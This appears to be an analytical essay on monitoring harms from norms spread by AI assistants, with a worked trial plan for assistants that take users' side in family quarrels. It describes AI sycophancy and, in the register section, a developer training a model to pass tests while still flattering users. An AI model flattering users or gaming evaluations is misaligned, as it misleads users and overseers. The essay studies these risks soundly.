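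Other evidence suggests that the norm did little by itself. Mularski and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Pain as the 5th Vital Sign Does Not Improve Quality of Pain Management*, compared 300 visits to a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles before it introduced pain scores with 300 visits afterwards, and found no improvement in how doctors managed pain. If doctors ignored the scores, the scores can't have caused many overdoses, at least at that clinic. Baker (2017), writing for the Joint Commission in *History of The Joint Commission's Pain Standards*, points out that opioid prescribing had been rising for years before 2001. The commission has an interest in that conclusion, but the earlier rise is real.

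The strongest reason to doubt that the pain standards were the main cause of the overdose deaths is a comparison between states. When Purdue Pharma launched the opioid OxyContin in 1996, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, and the company marketed OxyContin less there. Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, found that overdose deaths later grew much more slowly in those five states. Hospitals there had the same pain standards as hospitals elsewhere, so the standards alone can't explain the difference. The standards may still have made doctors more receptive to Purdue's marketing. The two causes are hard to separate, partly because Purdue helped to pay for the Joint Commission's educational programmes on pain. The norm probably contributed to the deaths, and marketing probably contributed more,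 but nobody has a reliable estimate of either share.

Institutions backed away from the norm without anyone settling whether it had caused harm. In 2009 the Joint Commission dropped its requirement to assess every patient for pain. In 2016 delegates of the American Medical Association voted to stop treating pain as a vital sign, and Medicare decided to remove the pain questions from its payment formula. Medicare said it knew of no studies linking the questions to opioid prescribing and was acting out of caution.

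Drug monitoring did detect part of the problem. In July 2001, after reports of abuse and deaths, the FDA put a boxed warning on OxyContin. But an overdose report records the drug and has no space for the hospital rule that led a nurse to ask for a higher dose. As a result, the regulator could act on OxyContin fifteen years before the profession abandoned the norm.

The standard took effect in every accredited hospital on the same day. Testing it in stages would have been the best way to catch the harm to hospital patients. A simple comparison needs about 150,000 patient-days with the new standard and as many without it to detect a rise in over-sedation as large as the one in Florida, and a handful of large hospitals accumulate that many in a year. It would need more if hospitals differ greatly from one another, but the Joint Commission accredited thousands. The Commission could have introduced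 the standard in a random half of them and had an answer by 2002 or 2003. The same split would have made it possible to compare overdoses at home, though these would have taken several years longer to show, and someone would have had to link prescriptions to death records.

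## How a norm differs from a drug

Doctors took far too long to see that putting babies to sleep on their fronts was killing some of them, but once they did, they didn't have to persuade anyone that a baby's death was a harm. A norm adopted through AI may be harder to correct, because adopting it may change how people judge its results.

### The case for correcting mistakes along the way

One argument for letting values change gradually is that nobody can be sure which values are right. If people adopt new norms a few at a time, they can drop the ones that turn out badly. Fixing values permanently, for instance by building them into a very powerful AI, requires getting them right the first time. But gradual change is safer only if people notice a mistake while they can still correct it.

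Some writers have proposed computing the right values instead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligent AI could reason this way about all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Nick Bostrom discusses the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

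Yudkowsky complained that other proposals for AI morality offered no way to recover if the programmers had chosen the wrong principles. In his scheme, the AI would predict what people would later regret and change course in advance, whereas under gradual change people find the mistake by living with it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the scheme, which are that it would be extremely difficult to build and that people's values might not converge. Nobody has built anything like it, so for now people have to learn from experience.

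According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher thought society was too complex for anyone to foresee the effects of redesigning it. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time to deal with a definite problem, such as unemployment, and keep adjusting it. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper describes the reformer as "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". Reformers who change many institutions at once can't tell which change had which effect.

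By this standard, a new default in an AI assistant is less cautious than it looks, because it can reach families, schools and employers in many countries within days. Popper's reformer would probably have tried the default on a small scale first.

John Stuart Mill had defended experiments with whole ways of life a century earlier. In *On Liberty*, he writes that people should be free to try different modes of life, short of injuring others, so that the worth of each can be "proved practically" (reproduced in Lee, *Experiments in Living*). The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own life was such an experiment (Schliesser 2024, *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*). Mill's father had raised him on the theories of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in amount. As a young man, Mill fell into a deep depression that Bentham's theory could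 neither explain nor relieve. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* describes how reading Wordsworth helped him recover and develop a different idea of a good life. Anderson argues that a conception of the good has to help people understand and overcome such a crisis, and that Bentham's failed to do so.

Mill's case is encouraging because he was raised on a doctrine and still discovered that something was wrong with it. But he could also read poets who saw life differently. And a boy whom the same upbringing had left content with a worse life would have had no crisis to write about.

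The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people could test value judgements much as scientists test hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* summarizes his view of a value judgement as a prediction that if you try something, you'll like it. For example, a woman who loves ice cream but can't digest lactose tries a lactose-free kind, finds that it tastes as good without the stomach ache, and changes what she eats. Drug monitoring follows similar logic, and it works because taking a drug doesn't change whether patients think a stomach ache is bad.

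### No fixed dose or composition

Every 5 mg tablet of a drug contains nearly the same thing, but an assistant's answer to a question about a sister depends on the wording of the question, what the user said earlier and the version of the model. If researchers found in 2031 that rifts between relatives had become more common, they would have to consider dozens of model versions from several companies as possible causes.

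Researchers can deal with much of this by measuring the norm instead of the product. They could give every version the same 1,000 written quarrels and record how often it takes the user's side. Suppose one version does so in 60% of cases and its successor in 30%. Someone who asked each for advice ten times would have received about nine answers that took their side, and researchers could compare that "dose" with other people's. Drug regulators face a milder form of the same problem with medicines made in living cells. These medicines vary slightly between batches, so regulators ask for the batch number in reports.

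Frequent updates can even help, because each one has a date. If a measure of users' behaviour changes direction just after a new version appears, that version is a plausible cause. This only works for effects that show up before the next update. A norm that harms people after five years will have gone through many versions by then, so researchers could at best attribute the harm to the norm as a whole.

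Standard test questions also miss some of the exposure. An assistant may respond differently to a user it remembers from months of conversation than to a stranger who describes a quarrel in writing. When someone repeats an assistant's reasoning to a friend, the friend is exposed too, and no developer can count that exposure.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

People disagree about the ethics of AI even in medicine, where they largely agree about injuries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of participants before a workshop for 29 researchers. They ranked putting broad principles into practice as the most significant challenge for trustworthy AI in healthcare, followed by getting the various parties to agree on requirements. At the workshop, participants also described the ethical requirements as complex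 and changing.

Popper's partial answer was that people agree more readily about misery than about happiness, because misery is familiar and new kinds of happiness are theoretical. A monitoring scheme could therefore concentrate on poverty, disease and violence and leave out whether people are living well. It could also publish facts without judging whether they are good or bad. If researchers report that fewer adults speak to a sibling every week, a priest and a family therapist can draw different conclusions.

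Somebody still has to decide what to measure, and in doing so they already take a side. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that societies can make terrible mistakes in opposite directions on the same issue, for example by fighting too many foreign wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants. There may be no cautious default, since an assistant that always urges reconciliation could do as much damage as one that never urges it.

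Concentrating on agreed forms of misery also leaves out anyone whose misery people don't agree to count. Williams gives the example of pigs. Americans slaughter about a hundred million a year, and if pigs matter morally to even a small degree, that could be a catastrophe. Pigs can't report harm, and most people who eat pork don't consider the slaughter harmful.

### A norm can outlast the AI that spread it

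When a regulator withdraws a drug, most patients have none of it left in their bodies within days or weeks. But people can keep following a model's advice after the model is switched off. Someone who learned from an assistant that she needn't call before visiting can keep believing it for the rest of her life and teach it to her children.

David Collingridge described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Williams mentions American towns where homes and shops are so far apart that people can get around only by car. If Americans decided to give up private cars, they would have to rebuild these towns almost completely. Customs are hard to change for further reasons.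 Dewey observed that people become attached to them, follow them without thinking, and keep following them long after forgetting why they began.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop through which AI could make this worse. Developers train models on what people say, the models influence people, and developers train the next models on what those people say. Users may take an assistant's agreement as independent support for their opinion when the assistant is partly repeating users' own views back to them.

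Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model with one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI forms its estimate from the users' estimates. It gives each user a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. Confidence that travels from the AI to the users and back takes two rounds, and on the way it is multiplied by

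(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in the early estimates grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate. The users become certain of a wrong answer, and later evidence can't change their minds. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cause this, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

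Whether lock-in happens that easily depends on how the AI combines its users' confidence. If it takes the average, so that λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also mention factors the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

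The researchers then simulated 100 people, using a small language model to play each one. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had drawn its views from theirs. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics tested, including whether a falling population is good for young people. Language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, and the simulated people never received any new evidence.

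The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The results for updates were more consistent. At each of three switches to a newer version, the trend bent downwards on the main measure, though not on every alternative measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

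Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. It does not show lock-in, because people might raise a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot without changing their values, and the study did not test whether the change would outlast the models. The rise and fall of "delve" in spoken English suggests that some habits do not outlast them, but a word is easy to drop. A norm is harder to undo once it has ended friendships or become part of a school's rules.

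The usual remedy is to make reversal easy from the start. Williams criticises the Americans who wrote Prohibition into their constitution in 1919, because later politicians who had seen its effects needed far more than a simple majority to repeal it. He recommends sunset clauses, which end a policy automatically unless people who have lived under it vote to keep it. A school that drafts its discipline policy with an AI assistant could set it to lapse after three years. Private advice has no text to expire, so this remedy cannot help the two sisters. A renewal vote is a good safeguard only if the voters can still recognise the policy's failures.

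### When adopting a norm changes the standard

Adopting a norm partly means judging things by it, so people may often come to see the harm a norm does them as good. No drug makes patients believe that liver failure is good for them. Opioids come closest, because they can make people want more of what is harming them.

Philosophers call a related problem adaptive preferences. Jon Elster introduced the term, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* recounts, for people who behave like the fox in the fable, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster saw this as an unconscious way of easing the pain of wanting something out of reach, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. People who adapt like this may report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant. For this reason, Martha Nussbaum has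 argued that governments should not judge the position of poor women by how satisfied the women say they are. The economist Amartya Sen described a 1944 health survey in Bengal, the year after a famine began, in which widowers often complained of poor health and widows hardly ever did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little.

The woman who stopped calling her sister could adapt in two ways. She may accept the assistant's view that the injured party needn't make the first move, and come to see the silence as a healthy boundary. Or her sister may stop answering, and she may then decide, like Elster's fox, that she never enjoyed her sister's company much. Either way, she would say in a survey that the advice had been good. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show how this might begin, since participants preferred the answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

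Dewey's test fails when trying something makes people like it, because the prediction "try it, and you'll like it" then comes true whether or not the thing is good. Schliesser discusses an early example, Robert Owen's mill village at New Lanark in Scotland. Owen presented the village as an experiment that had proved his social principles, but he also had the villagers taught those principles from a very early age, so their approval would have been poor evidence that the principles were right. Popper thought that utopian planners always end up doing something similar, moulding people to fit the new society when it doesn't suit them.

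A toy model shows how this could affect a reporting system. Suppose that a share a of the population has adopted a norm. Each adopter does the same amount of harm, to people chosen at random, and only non-adopters recognise it as harm. Total harm is then proportional to a, but reports are proportional to a(1 − a).

| Share who have adopted the norm (a) | Relative harm | Relative number of reports | Share of harm that the victim recognises |
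|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |

As adoption rises from 50% to 90%, harm rises by 80% and reports fall by 64%. An official would receive as many reports at 90% adoption as at 10%, though there would be nine times as much harm. The reports themselves disappear in this case, whereas when AI systems merely share a norm, the reports still arrive but disproportionality ratios fall.

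Latency makes the decline much worse. If harm takes L years to appear, the number of reports at time t is proportional to

a(t − L) × (1 − a(t))

because the harm comes from people who adopted the norm L years ago, while the victims judge it by today's standards. Suppose that the norm spreads along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, from 10% to 90% of people in four years, and that L is five. Reports then peak at about a seventieth of the level they would have reached without the delay. If the norm takes 16 years to spread instead, they peak at about 45% of that level, some 30 times as high. For delayed harms, slow adoption is valuable largely because it leaves people around who can still object.

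The model is too pessimistic if some adopters go on recognising the harm. If a share r of them do, reports are proportional to

a × (1 − (1 − r) × a)

If r is 0.2, reports fall by only 16% as adoption rises from 50% to 90%. If r is 0.5 or higher, reports never fall as adoption rises, but they grow more slowly than the harm. Nobody has measured r for any AI norm, and it would be worth measuring.

A change of standard can also be an improvement, as when someone stops believing she owes her violent brother a weekly visit. *In defense of adaptive preferences (2009)* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal of a preference can separate the good ones from the bad. Relying on that appraisal respects people's judgement, but the appraisal may have adapted along with the preference. Serene Khader, whose book is discussed in the Notre Dame review, objects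 to treating women as mere victims of their cultures when they may be choosing reasonably among poor options. Researchers would make the same mistake if they dismissed every contented user of an AI assistant as brainwashed.

### What still works when standards change

Investigators can count outcomes that are bad under almost any norm, such as death and destitution. Official records already contain most of these, so investigators don't have to rely on complaints. At the Florida cancer centre that treated patients according to their pain scores, patients became more satisfied, and only the count of over-sedation cases revealed the harm. Nussbaum's list of what every person should be able to do and be, which begins with living a life of normal length and having good health, could suggest further measures.

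Such outcomes are crude measures, however. Suppose a norm causes 10,000 rifts a year and one in a thousand leads to a suicide. In a country with 40,000 suicides a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about 200, so nobody would notice the extra 10. Counting deaths would also miss the other 9,990 rifts.

Regret is a more sensitive sign of harm, because people can regret almost anything, including a life that their upbringing taught them to value. The most useful witnesses may be people who followed a norm for years and then gave it up, since they know both ways of living. Mill thought that people who had experienced two pleasures were the best judges of which is better. But people who give up a norm are mostly those it suited least, so their regret can't show how common the harm is, and people who adapted completely have no regret to report.

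A regulator could also ask people who never adopted the norm to judge it, perhaps the other sister or people in a country where assistants behave differently. Schliesser describes the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's interpretation of Mill, in which society's arrangements are better justified when fewer people share the same idea of the good, because groups that live differently keep testing one another's views. The regulator would need to find these judges early, because they become scarcer as a norm spreads and the last people to resist it will probably be unusual in other ways.

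People who haven't adopted a norm may also be wrong about it. Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" look at the future his AI would create and accept or reject it. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether slavery should end if it led to this. A panel from 1800 with a veto might have blocked a major moral improvement. When outsiders disapprove of a norm's results, investigators learn that standards have diverged, but they still have to work out whose standard is better.

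People can also record their standards before they adopt a norm. Researchers could ask 5,000 adults today how long a silence between siblings would worry them, and what change over ten years would make them think that assistants were giving bad advice. Ten years later, they could compare those answers with what had happened and ask people the same questions again. If long silences had become more common and worried people less, the researchers would know that both behaviour and standards had changed, whereas without the earlier answers they would see only that people were content.

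This takes little effort, but nobody can do it afterwards. It is already late to do it for the habit of taking the user's side, though many people have probably not yet asked an assistant about a family quarrel. A recorded standard also covers only the failures that people thought of at the time. It has the same flaw as the panel from 1800, because the earlier standard may be the mistaken one. It is safer to treat a breach of the standard as a reason to investigate than as proof of harm.

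### Mistakes that nobody would report

None of these checks would catch a mistaken norm that nearly everyone has adopted, that causes few deaths and little regret, and that no earlier standard condemns. Williams argues that our society is probably making moral mistakes on a huge scale without knowing it. Almost every past society did so, often with a clear conscience. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people.

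Williams also argues from probability. Suppose people are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as how they treat prisoners or the world's poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. The judgements probably aren't independent, because each person forms them all with the same habits of thought, which could raise the chance that all are right. But a list of 15 is short and omits any mistake that nobody has thought of yet.

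He concludes that a society needs to be able to recognise a mistake and then change course, and that both abilities are worth large sacrifices. Recognising a mistake often requires combining several kinds of knowledge. In one of his examples, a philosopher knows that it is wrong to kill self-aware animals needlessly, a scientist knows that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer can design a net that spares them. The dolphins keep dying until somebody puts this knowledge together and persuades the fishermen or the legislature.

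Drug-style monitoring can supply only some of that knowledge. Roman officials could have kept perfect records of every crucifixion and still thought the law was working well. Somebody had to argue that crucifying people was wrong, and others had to be willing to listen. If most people come to work out their moral opinions with a few assistants that share the same norm, fewer people may argue that the norm is wrong.

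## A monitoring plan for one AI norm, worked through

Monitoring can give people who argue about a norm some facts, though it can't settle whether the norm is right. For assistants that take the user's side in personal conflicts, the most useful fact would be whether more relatives stop speaking to each other. Nobody appears to be collecting that data. Many parts of a system that could collect it already exist, though some exist only for hospital software.

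Leading models already have this habit, so it is too late to keep a group of users from being exposed to it. A developer would instead have to test the effect of reducing it. Suppose its current model takes the user's side in 60% of a set of written test quarrels, and it has trained a more balanced model that does so in 30%. The developer gives most users the balanced model and keeps a random group on the current one for five years. If taking sides breaks up families, the group on the current model should have a higher rate of rifts. A developer about to introduce a new norm could use the same plan, keeping a random group on the model without the norm.

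### What hospitals are starting to do

Peter Embí, a professor of biomedical informatics, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. Embí (2024) defines it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing adverse effects of algorithms in health care, by analogy with pharmacovigilance. In a statement from the Regenstrief Institute, a medical research centre, he said that an algorithm performs differently with new data, settings and users, so a helpful tool can start to do harm after its release.

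*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an AI equivalent for each drug monitoring practice. The most useful one for norms replaces rechallenge, in which a patient takes the drug again. Engineers can rerun an AI system on the same input, and remove or replace one component at a time to see which caused the error. An investigator could send the woman's question about her sister to last year's model and to this year's, and see which one tells her to keep her distance. This would help establish what advice she got, though not whether the advice ended the relationship.

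Very little of this happens yet, even in medicine. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

The FDA has begun to fill the gap. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in AI devices' inputs and performance. In late 2026 the agency also contracted ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, to track how these devices perform in real use, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data and that ECRI will publish dashboards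 and evaluations. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. In August, ECRI (2026) announced that its existing network for reporting problems would also take reports of AI errors.

This is a good precedent in that an outside organisation, rather than the manufacturers, will assess the devices. But twelve months of data will mostly show errors and declining accuracy, and a harm that takes five years to appear would not show up. Hospitals are also wary of the work involved. When the FDA asked for comments on measuring real-world performance, the American Hospital Association urged it to concentrate on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. An assistant's advice about a forgotten birthday would be a very low priority under any ranking by risk.

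### A register of what the assistant does

The plan first needs a dated public record of changes in the assistant's behaviour, so that researchers can later match changes in people's lives to changes in the advice they received.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is a partial version of this. The revision of 29 October 2026 has its own dated web page. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the revision reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also adds defaults on supporting people's agency and following relevant social norms.

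At least one new passage is relevant to family quarrels. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes guidance about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help the user think, but must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. A model that followed this guidance might ask the woman how she would feel in a year about her silence. That could plausibly reduce side-taking, so a researcher in 2031 would want to know when the practice began.

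The Spec doesn't give that date. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, notes that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The new behaviour will probably arrive over several releases. The changes are also hard to identify from the text. There is a changelog, but OpenAI moved or reworded so many passages that Mowshowitz worked from a specially made comparison of the two versions.

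Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts it with the Spec because it emphasises character and virtue more than rules. Whether or not that is a better way to train a model, it makes the constitution a worse register than the Spec, because nobody can work out from a description of good character how often Claude will tell people that their sister is in the wrong.

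A useful register would therefore record measurements alongside intentions. For each version, the developer would enter:

- when it reached users, in which countries and in what share of conversations
- how often it takes the user's side in 1,000 standard quarrels, some of them with a long invented history of earlier conversations
- any change to the model's standing instructions, which can alter behaviour overnight without new training
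- where the developer keeps a working copy for later tests

An outside body should write the quarrels used in the test and keep half of them secret from the developer. Otherwise the developer could train the model to do well on the test while it continues to flatter users outside the test.

### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

If people choose what to measure after seeing the results, researchers can nearly always find something that got worse and the developer something that got better. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a November 2026 article about software for detecting bowel disease, recommends writing the whole monitoring plan before release. The plan should state the baseline, the thresholds for an alert, how often someone reviews the data, who is responsible, and what would lead to withdrawal. Developers of AI assistants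 could copy this list almost word for word.

For the side-taking assistant, a workable main outcome is that a participant has had no contact for at least a year with a parent, sibling or adult child they were in touch with at the start. This is easy to ask about and doesn't require the participant to blame anyone. It would count escapes from violent relatives along with pointless estrangements, so the survey should also ask whether the participant felt unsafe. The researchers should report those cases separately.

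The plan should have only one main outcome. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. They can correct for this by testing each at the 0.5% level, but then they need about 70% more people to have the same chance of detecting a real effect.

### Who stays on the old behaviour

A holdback group consists of users or places that a developer deliberately keeps on the old version for comparison. Developers already have the tools for this because they run A/B tests, but they would have trouble maintaining a holdback group for five years. Few people would accept a five-year-old model, and the lives of those who did might differ from other people's for many reasons besides the model's advice about relatives.

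The developer would have to withhold the behaviour while still updating the model. Each release would have two versions that differ only in how they handle personal conflicts, and the developer would test both on the standard quarrels to see whether the gap between 60% and 30% remained. This would require some extra training and testing with each release. It might also fail, because training a model to disagree more about personal conflicts could make it disagree more about everything.

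Getting consent is harder. Companies rarely ask users before an A/B test, which seems fine when they are testing the colour of a button. Giving people advice for five years that may damage their families is closer to a medical trial. The developer could invite users the first time they ask about a family quarrel, explain that they would receive one of two styles of advice and answer yearly questions about their relatives, and assign a style only to those who agree. The explanation can't say too much about the styles, or participants will discount the advice. The people who agree will also differ from those who refuse, so the result may not apply to everyone.

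Inviting people at that moment also lets the trial be smaller. If only one user in ten ever asks about a quarrel, a trial that included all users would dilute the effect tenfold and so need about 100 times as many people.

Another objection is that the holdback group may miss out on an improvement. Medical trials face the same problem, and doctors usually consider a trial acceptable while informed people are unsure which treatment is better. That seems to be the case here. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, side-taking answers made people less willing to apologise, but a balanced assistant might persuade some people to go back to relatives who mistreat them. Where a user mentions violence, both groups should get the best answer available, unaltered by the trial.

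### How many people it would take

Suppose that 10% of people with the balanced assistant have such a rift after five years, and that the side-taking assistant raises this to 10.5%. Among ten million people who asked about a quarrel, that increase would mean 50,000 extra rifts.

Each person either has a rift or doesn't, so the variance of one person's outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the risk. For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference between them is

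√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured one below that line about half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

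n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.105 × 0.895) / 0.005² ≈ 57,700

The trial therefore needs about 57,700 people in each group, mostly because the rise it has to detect, half a point, is so small. If the rise were 1 point, about 14,700 people in each group would be enough.

This calculation ignores the effect of both sisters having the same kind of assistant. To capture that, the developer would have to assign whole communities. People in the same town resemble each other, so each extra person from a town adds less information than a person from somewhere new. Statisticians measure the resemblance by the intracluster correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between communities and not within them. With m people in each community, the required number rises by a factor called the design effect:

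1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01 multiply the required sample size by 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The trial then needs about 634,000 people, or 634 communities, in each group.

Larger communities would hardly help, because the trial needs at least 577 communities in each group (57,700 × 0.01), however many people each one contains. Using more communities with fewer interviews in each would be much cheaper. With 100 interviews per community, the design effect would be 1.99, and each group would need about 1,150 communities but only 115,000 interviews.

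Assigning towns would capture the influence of friends, neighbours and local employers, but only some of the influence of family, because sisters often live in different towns. No formula can fix this. Getting consent from every resident is also impossible, so a local authority would have to agree on their behalf and let people opt out.

### What five years of follow-up adds

Some participants will drop out because they move, change their email addresses or get tired of the questions. If 10% of those remaining drop out each year, about 59% (0.9⁵) will be left after five years. The trial with individual assignment must therefore start with 57,700 / 0.9⁵, or about 97,700 people in each group.

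The community trial needs only slightly more communities if people drop out. With 590 people left in each community, the design effect falls from 10.99 to about 6.9, and the number of communities needed rises from 634 to about 674.

| Assignment | Needed per group if nobody drops out | Needed per group if 10% drop out each year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 57,700 | 97,700 |
| Communities of 1,000 | 634,000 | 674,000 |

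These increases make up for the lost numbers but do nothing about bias, which is the more serious danger, since someone who has just cut off her family may not want to answer a survey about it. Suppose the two versions of the assistant are equally harmless, with 10% of people in both groups having a rift. In one group, 59% of people stay to the end, whether or not they have a rift. In the other, 59% of people without a rift stay but only 56% of people with one. The researchers would measure a rate of 10% in the first group and 9.5% in the second, a false difference almost as large as the effect they are looking for. A bigger trial would only make them more confident in it. They would need to try hard to reach dropouts, perhaps by paying them to answer a single final question, and check whether the two groups lost different kinds of people.

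Participants could also use rival assistants. If people assigned the balanced assistant took half their quarrels to a competitor that sides with them, the difference between the groups would shrink to about a quarter of a point, and the trial would need four times as many people, about 231,000 per group before allowing for dropouts.

Large developers could still recruit enough people for individual assignment. If one in twenty invited users agreed, enrolling both groups of 97,700 would take about 3.9 million invitations. Paying an assumed $10 for each completed survey, with one survey at the start and one a year for five years, would cost about $9 million. A developer would probably need a government's help for the community trial.

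The holdback group's possible loss is also fairly small. If taking sides raises the risk by half a percentage point, leaving 97,700 people on the old behaviour would cause about 490 rifts. Those rifts would do real harm to the families, so the researchers should check the results each year and stop early if the harm turns out to be large, using the stricter thresholds that repeated checks require.

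### Studying conversations without reading them

The researchers also need to know what advice people got. The obvious source is their conversations, which are about as private as any data a company holds. Anthropic described a partial solution called Clio in 2024. An Anthropic model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups that come from too few people. Staff can then see that many users ask about, say, wedding disputes, without opening anyone's chat. Anthropic has since used this kind of analysis to study which values Claude expresses in real conversations and how often people turn to it for emotional support.

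A tool like Clio could count how often people ask about quarrels and how often the assistant takes their side. It could also show whether the standard test quarrels, on which the whole register depends, resemble real ones. But its totals wouldn't show how many relationships end. It is also designed to produce results about groups, while the trial has to link the advice each person received to that person's survey answers.

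The developer could run a program on its own servers that counts how many quarrels each consenting participant raised in their chats and in how many of them the assistant sided with the participant. The developer would send researchers only those two numbers, labelled with a code instead of a name. The program would probably be another language model and might share the biases of the one it is evaluating, so human readers should check its counts against conversations that volunteers donate. The sister never consented to any analysis of her behaviour, which is a good reason to keep the numbers crude.

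Stein and Dunlop's *Safe beyond sale* (2024), a proposal for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says outsiders need to know who uses AI, how they use it and what harm results. They are cautious about monitoring how people use AI, because they think governments that scan people's chats limit political freedom, especially where politics is turning authoritarian. They suggest that consumer products may need less monitoring of conversations and more field tests of the effects on people, which favours a trial with volunteers over a search through everyone's messages. They are more willing to have companies share aggregate data, and point out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies.

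### Reports and surveys outside the trial

A reporting channel could reveal problems that a trial's designers didn't think to test for, such as an assistant handling quarrels over inheritance especially badly. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must already provide a reporting channel, which could take these reports too. The form could automatically fill in the model version, which Balendran and colleagues want every report to include. Reporting lost friendships should be voluntary. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reporting for milder harms, because broad or vague duties flood a system with poor reports.

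Repeated surveys of the general public would cover people who don't use the assistant, including relatives of those who do. Governments already run large household surveys, and adding a few questions would cost little. They could ask when people last spoke to their siblings, whether they take personal problems to an assistant, and how long a silence they would consider worrying. The last question would also record people's standards before those standards change. Researchers could then compare the answers over time with the dates in the register.

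Surveys of an ordinary size can't replace the trial. If researchers surveyed 10,000 different people each year, the smallest change they could reliably detect in a 10% rate from one year to another would be about 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the assumed effect. They would still have to work out what had caused the change. Surveys would be more useful for measuring how many people ask assistants about their families and whether attitudes to estrangement are changing.

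### Who runs it

A developer shouldn't be the only judge of this trial. People prefer the side-taking answers and are more likely to come back for them, so a finding of harm would cost the developer money. The developer could bias the result without falsifying anything, for example by making less effort to follow up with dropouts in one group.

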